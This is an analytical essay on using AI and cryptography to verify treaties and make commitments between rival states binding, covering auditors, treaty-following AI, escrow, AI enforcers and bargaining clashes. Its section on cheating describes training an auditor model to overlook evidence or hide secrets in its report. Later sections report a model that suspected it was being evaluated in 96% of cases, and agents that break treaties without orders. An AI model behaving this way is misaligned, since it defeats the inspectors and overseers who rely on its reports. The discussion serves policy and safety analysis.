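Rivals can answer some questions about each other without an auditor by using cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data, so that the parties learn the result but not each other's inputs. The security of these methods rests on mathematics, so the parties do not have to trust whoever runs the computer. However, someone has to write each question in advance as an exact program. A program written to add up the missiles in a ledger will not detect that the ledger looks suspiciously like last year's. Computing on encrypted data is also far slower than running ordinary software, which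 is a serious drawback for anything as large as a language model.

Secure hardware is faster than purely cryptographic methods but, unlike them, requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer and prevent physical tampering. Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, support confidential computing, which shields data even from the machine's operator and provides evidence of which program ran. An AI auditor would probably run on such hardware.

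*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. Ben Harack of Oxford thinks the method could be used at scale today for commercial AI. But its designers did not have attacks by great powers in mind, and he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

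The cryptography may also need replacing. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency.

### Treaties about AI

Using AI to verify a missile treaty is a different task from verifying a treaty about AI. The first requires an auditor with good judgement, while verifying limits on training AI models mainly requires ways to find computer chips and establish what they have been used for, and much of that work requires no AI.

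*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment of how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
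|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

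The political limits arise because a state that shares knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Weapons are the hardest case because they move around and their owners have strong reasons to keep the details secret.

Harack and colleagues propose regulating data centres with special hardware that produces a cryptographic commitment to each computation. This short code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can use the code to check that nothing has changed. The state under inspection would later bring its data to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would check the data against the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The inspecting state could keep its test questions secret so that the other side could not train a model just to pass them.

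The fingerprints could come from existing chips' confidential-computing features or from new equipment attached to the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install the network equipment after as little as several months of focused work, though its cost and difficulty at scale are still uncertain. New mechanisms inside the AI chips would take several years to spread. The neutral data centre also needs further research, and the five-year estimate assumes governments make a serious effort.

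A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would restrict AI much more severely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for many models near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring.

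The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep chips outside a monitored site if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need two to four years to reach the upper limit on training, but could pass the lower limit in a week or two. Chip counts alone would therefore not reveal every training run that needed approval.

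The limits would also become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To offset that, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. The draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Few governments would readily accept this, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

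The two proposals differ on how much people need to see for themselves. Harack hopes that code can replace much of the work of human inspectors. The MIRI draft would first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, because MIRI doubts that remote methods are ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a possible intermediate step, a secure monitoring computer attached to each AI chip. This computer would do less demanding work than the chip, so it might be easier to make, but MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to protect against determined cheating.

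### Ways to cheat

A state could show the auditor a factory that follows the rules and build missiles at another. However skilled the auditor is at reading records, it cannot find a site that has left no trace in them. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. This should work fairly well for large data centres, which need a lot of power and specialised chips, but less well for small ones. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft does not rely on voluntary declarations.

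The records may be false. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a missile ledger since a certain date, but not that the ledger was accurate on that date. This is less of a problem in data centres, where hardware can record a computation as it happens. A missile factory would need cameras or other sensors that the host could not control, and those might reveal the secrets that the auditor was supposed to protect. Forethought expects auditing to be much harder when the host is doctoring its data, perhaps with AI of its own. It suggests starting with prototypes built to detect whether they are in a real environment or a counterfeit one.

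Tampering with the auditor may be the hardest problem to rule out. Harack points out that both sides can inspect every byte of the verification code. This works well for a short program that counts missiles, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. One side might train the model to overlook a certain kind of evidence, or to hide a secret in the wording of its report. Restricting the report to a few fixed answers would make leaks harder, but it would also remove the explanations that make an AI auditor more useful than a simple program. Each side could also supply its own auditor and compare the results, though if the auditors disagreed, the two sides would still have to argue about which one to believe.

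Who builds the hardware matters too. A government may suspect that a rival's chip manufacturer has added a hidden function, and there is no practical way to examine an entire advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer simple verification devices that do not need the most advanced factories. Rival states could make these together or test them after production. Nobody has a comparable method for building a language model that both sides would trust.

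## Can AI make promises between rival states binding?

A perfect inspection would show each state what its rival is doing today, but not what the rival will do once it has grown stronger. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fear of what a stronger rival will do can cause war even between states that have no secrets from each other. If so, some wars will be just as likely even with better bargaining and inspection.

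### Why full information is not enough

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 10 and settles who gets the prize in both years. B is growing stronger, so A would win a war 70% of the time this year but only 20% of the time next year. Both sides know all this, and B makes the final offer each year.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize this year, which is 100. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to A, so B will concede no more than 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to A, so A attacks.

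The war leaves B with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Both states would prefer to war a deal that gave A the whole prize this year and between 30 and 50 next year. At 40, for example, A would get 140 and B would get 60. B would promise this now. But next year B could offer 10 instead, and A's best option would be to accept. An AI auditor with access to all of B's records could not reassure A, because A already understands B's position correctly.

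Whether A fights depends on the size and speed of the shift. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, B would have to concede 30 next year, and peace would be worth as much to A as war. If it fell to 10%, A would fight even if A made the final offers, because B could get 80 by fighting next year and would not accept less. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the amount a state can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the states would save by avoiding war.

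Powell thinks that explanations of war based on private information are wrong about some important wars. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, partly because they did not know how much he wanted. As Britain learned more, it became less willing to settle. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East. Private information may also be a poor explanation for long civil wars. The opposing sides usually understand each other's strength after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

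B can keep the peace in other ways without a binding promise. It could pay A an extra 20 this year, if it had the money. It could also limit its own strength so that A's chance of winning never fell below 40%. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. AI verification could help with such limits, since an inspector can check a limit on missiles but not a promise of future generosity. Limits are harder to accept when a state's growing strength comes from its economy, or from AI that it also wants for other purposes.

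### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied a kind of promise that needs no outside enforcer. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who choose computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the other's code. His main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, so both end up with 1.

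Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

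Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, A's program could defect half the time while B's always cooperated. A would average 4 and B only 1.5, which is still more than the 1 B would get by refusing. So even if two players can make a deal binding, they still have to agree on which deal to make.

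Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a sturdier program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its choice. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the copying and proving programs also cooperate with each other, so the players need not agree on one design beforehand.

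This transfers poorly to states. B could submit a program that promised A 40 next year, then replace it when the time came. It could also leave the program running and send in its army. Tennenholtz's computer only chooses the players' moves, and the theory assumes the players then carry them out. States may also lack full access to each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency a strong assumption, since in practice one party may be able to question another's AI model without seeing how it works inside.

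Binding code is more realistic where the promised action takes place on a computer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove that an operation respects agreed limits before the operation can run. A computer checks the proof, so the parties need not trust each other's agents. Two states might use a similar system to control payments from a joint account, though it would not stop either from invading the other.

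### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Governments may soon do much of their work through AI agents, so their behaviour will affect whether treaties hold. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, fear that ordinary agents would weaken treaties. A human official might refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. An AI agent that simply served its government would have less reason to do any of this. It might also break a treaty without orders if it judged that this would help its government, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines carried out people's requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

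One proposal is treaty-following AI, meaning agents that generally obey their government but refuse actions that would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of an agreed arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance exceeded the level the treaty allowed.

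In the two-year example, B could have such agents manage its payments to A. If B's leaders ordered them to pay 10 instead of the promised 40, the agents would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider a similar case, in which a country leading in AI promises to share the benefits with countries that are behind. Those countries would have little means of enforcing the promise once the gap had grown, but Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents could make it nearly irrevocable.

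But B's leaders could give the same order to human officials, or to agents in a department that the treaty did not cover. They could also retrain the agents, since anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. A would therefore need to check that B had installed the right model and that nobody had altered it since. Such inspections would be demanding, and B would have strong military reasons to resist them.

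The legal judgement of AI systems is also uncertain. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and then decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which AI-written arguments received average to superior scores in an international moot court competition, though judges found their substantive legal analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly explained how to identify customary international law but had not followed that method themselves. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too brittle to use in this way. Newer models are more capable, but that does not entirely solve the problem, because a very skilled legal reasoner could also produce a convincing excuse for a breach.

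### Deposits and rules that restrain a stronger state

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to the United States. If American AI moved far ahead of everyone else's, rivals might fear for their survival and attack while they still could. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could give one country such an advantage, but they think a rival's belief in that advantage might be enough to cause a war. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone.

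They identify two general difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes what the existing leaders want. A sincere promise from one president may therefore do little to reassure a rival about what the next one will do.

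These problems weaken many familiar signals of good faith. An aggressive government would be as willing as a peaceful one to spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, since avoiding war now would let it dominate its rivals later. A public promise might not help much either, because American voters may not care if their government breaks a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be strong enough to punish it for doing so.

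Patell and Guest consider escrow more promising. A state deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it only if it breaks its promise. In the two-year example, B would gain 30 by conceding 10 instead of the promised 40. If B would also lose a deposit worth more than 30 by cheating, it would do better to keep its promise. The third party would have to judge whether B had cheated, and A would have a reason to accuse B falsely.

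The deposit could be AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the chips would remain useful, they could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a deposit with a return date might only delay an attack. It would still be hard to choose an amount that was politically acceptable now and large enough to deter an attack after a power shift. A dominant country might also recover the deposit by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at about the same time.

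Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. Patell and Guest compare this to treaty-following AI. They think it could send a useful signal, especially if changing the rule required a public process. Turning the rule into a guarantee would be much harder, because the United States would have to show that it had no secret AI systems and that its existing systems would not help build successors without the rule. Even an AI system that refused to plan an attack might do ordinary scientific research that later made one possible.

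Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that felt certain of both American dominance and American hostility. But most rivals will be less certain, and partial reassurance may be enough for them. In the two-year example, suppose both states thought there was only a 50% chance that B would grow stronger, and that otherwise A's chance of winning would stay at 70%. A could then expect B to concede 10 next year if B grew stronger and 60 if it did not, or 35 on average. Peace would be worth up to 135 to A, compared with 130 for war.

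### An AI enforcer

All these proposals leave each state in control of its own armed forces. A more ambitious idea is to give some of those forces to an AI system that both states trust to punish whichever one breaks the agreement. Courts and police enforce agreements within a country, and the American states gave a federal government power over themselves. Rival great powers have never trusted a common institution with enough force to control them. They might trust an AI system more if they trained it together, inspected it and shared custody of its weights. The system would not have to be perfect, since a state might accept some risk to avoid a war.

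An enforcer that could make B pay 40 next year would remove A's reason to attack. But it would have to be strong enough to overcome B after B's rise, and A would have to trust it this year. AI seems likely to speed up shifts in power before anyone can build such an enforcer, since AI is already advancing quickly and no such enforcer exists. A state falling behind might then have only a few months to choose between fighting and trusting an untested machine. The greater danger would give leaders more reason to negotiate, but also more reason to strike first.

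Certifying an enforcer would be difficult even if the states had plenty of time. They could stage treaty violations and check whether it responded correctly, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model would behave differently outside a test. An enforcer might also mistake a real violation for another test. And the states could not easily rehearse the most important case, in which a great power breaks a major treaty.

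### When binding commitments clash

Two AI delegates could still end up in conflict even if all commitments were reliable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, published a model of this problem in June 2026. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that the agents have no private information and that every commitment they make is credible, which rules out Fearon's two main causes of war. In the model, conflict happens because the agents can commit to incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource.

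In the earlier one-year dispute over a prize worth 100, war had an expected value of 60 for A and 20 for B. Suppose A's delegate commits to refusing anything below 75, while B's delegate commits to conceding no more than 65. If neither delegate can back down, the states go to war, even though both would have done better with a settlement giving A either 65 or 75.

More intelligent delegates would not necessarily avoid this. Each has a reason to commit early so that the other must adapt, and each may have to choose without knowing what the other has done. A delegate might refuse to learn about the other's commitments, to show that an early demand could not influence it. If both did this, neither would discover the clash in time. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents' expectations will match, as an equilibrium would require. However, his model leaves out reputation and the choices of human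 developers, either of which might make such clashes less common.

One remedy would be a renegotiation wrapper, a rule that lets delegates replace incompatible demands with a compromise if both have such a rule. In the example, they might settle on 70. Another is a surrogate goal, an added aim that draws an opponent's threats away from what the delegate's principal really values, so that a threat does less real harm if carried out. Researchers hope to use such methods to achieve safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than under the original method. But if A knew that a wrapper would always set the compromise halfway between the two demands, it would have a reason to demand 80 instead of 75.

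### Threats, cliques and lock-in

Forethought warns that binding threats could enable extortion, as do Hammond and colleagues. In the one-year dispute, A could bind itself to attack unless B conceded 79. B would get 21 by giving in and an average of 20 by fighting, so it would give in. B could do the same to A if it acted first, so both states might rush into commitments they had not thought through. Patell and Guest add that if the United States could bind its own AI systems, adversaries might try to coerce it into unreasonable commitments.

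Automatic punishments could also go wrong by accident. Patell and Guest discuss a mechanism that would disable a country's important military or financial systems if it launched a first strike. The Iran nuclear deal had a loosely similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A faulty sensor or forged evidence could cause a disaster if nobody could stop the punishment, but a dominant state might find a way to exploit any means of stopping it.

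Forethought's concern about small groups is especially serious for commitment tools. People planning a coup also have a commitment problem, since each must worry that another will betray the plot. This distrust helps protect everyone else, and AI that made the plotters' promises binding would weaken that protection. Similarly, if the AI systems of a few great powers were loyal to their leaders personally, those leaders could make a deal at the expense of their own citizens and other countries, then have the systems enforce it.

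Forethought also warns that such tools could make bad decisions permanent. Patell and Guest give a technical reason for concern. To preserve a rule through many generations of AI systems, developers might have to give up some of their ability to change the systems' goals, and they would need that ability if something went wrong. A right to withdraw from the agreement would reduce this danger, but B could then withdraw just when keeping its promise became a burden. A fixed expiry date might work better. B's promise in the two-year example has to last only until the end of the second year, and a real rival might need protection only until it had caught up.
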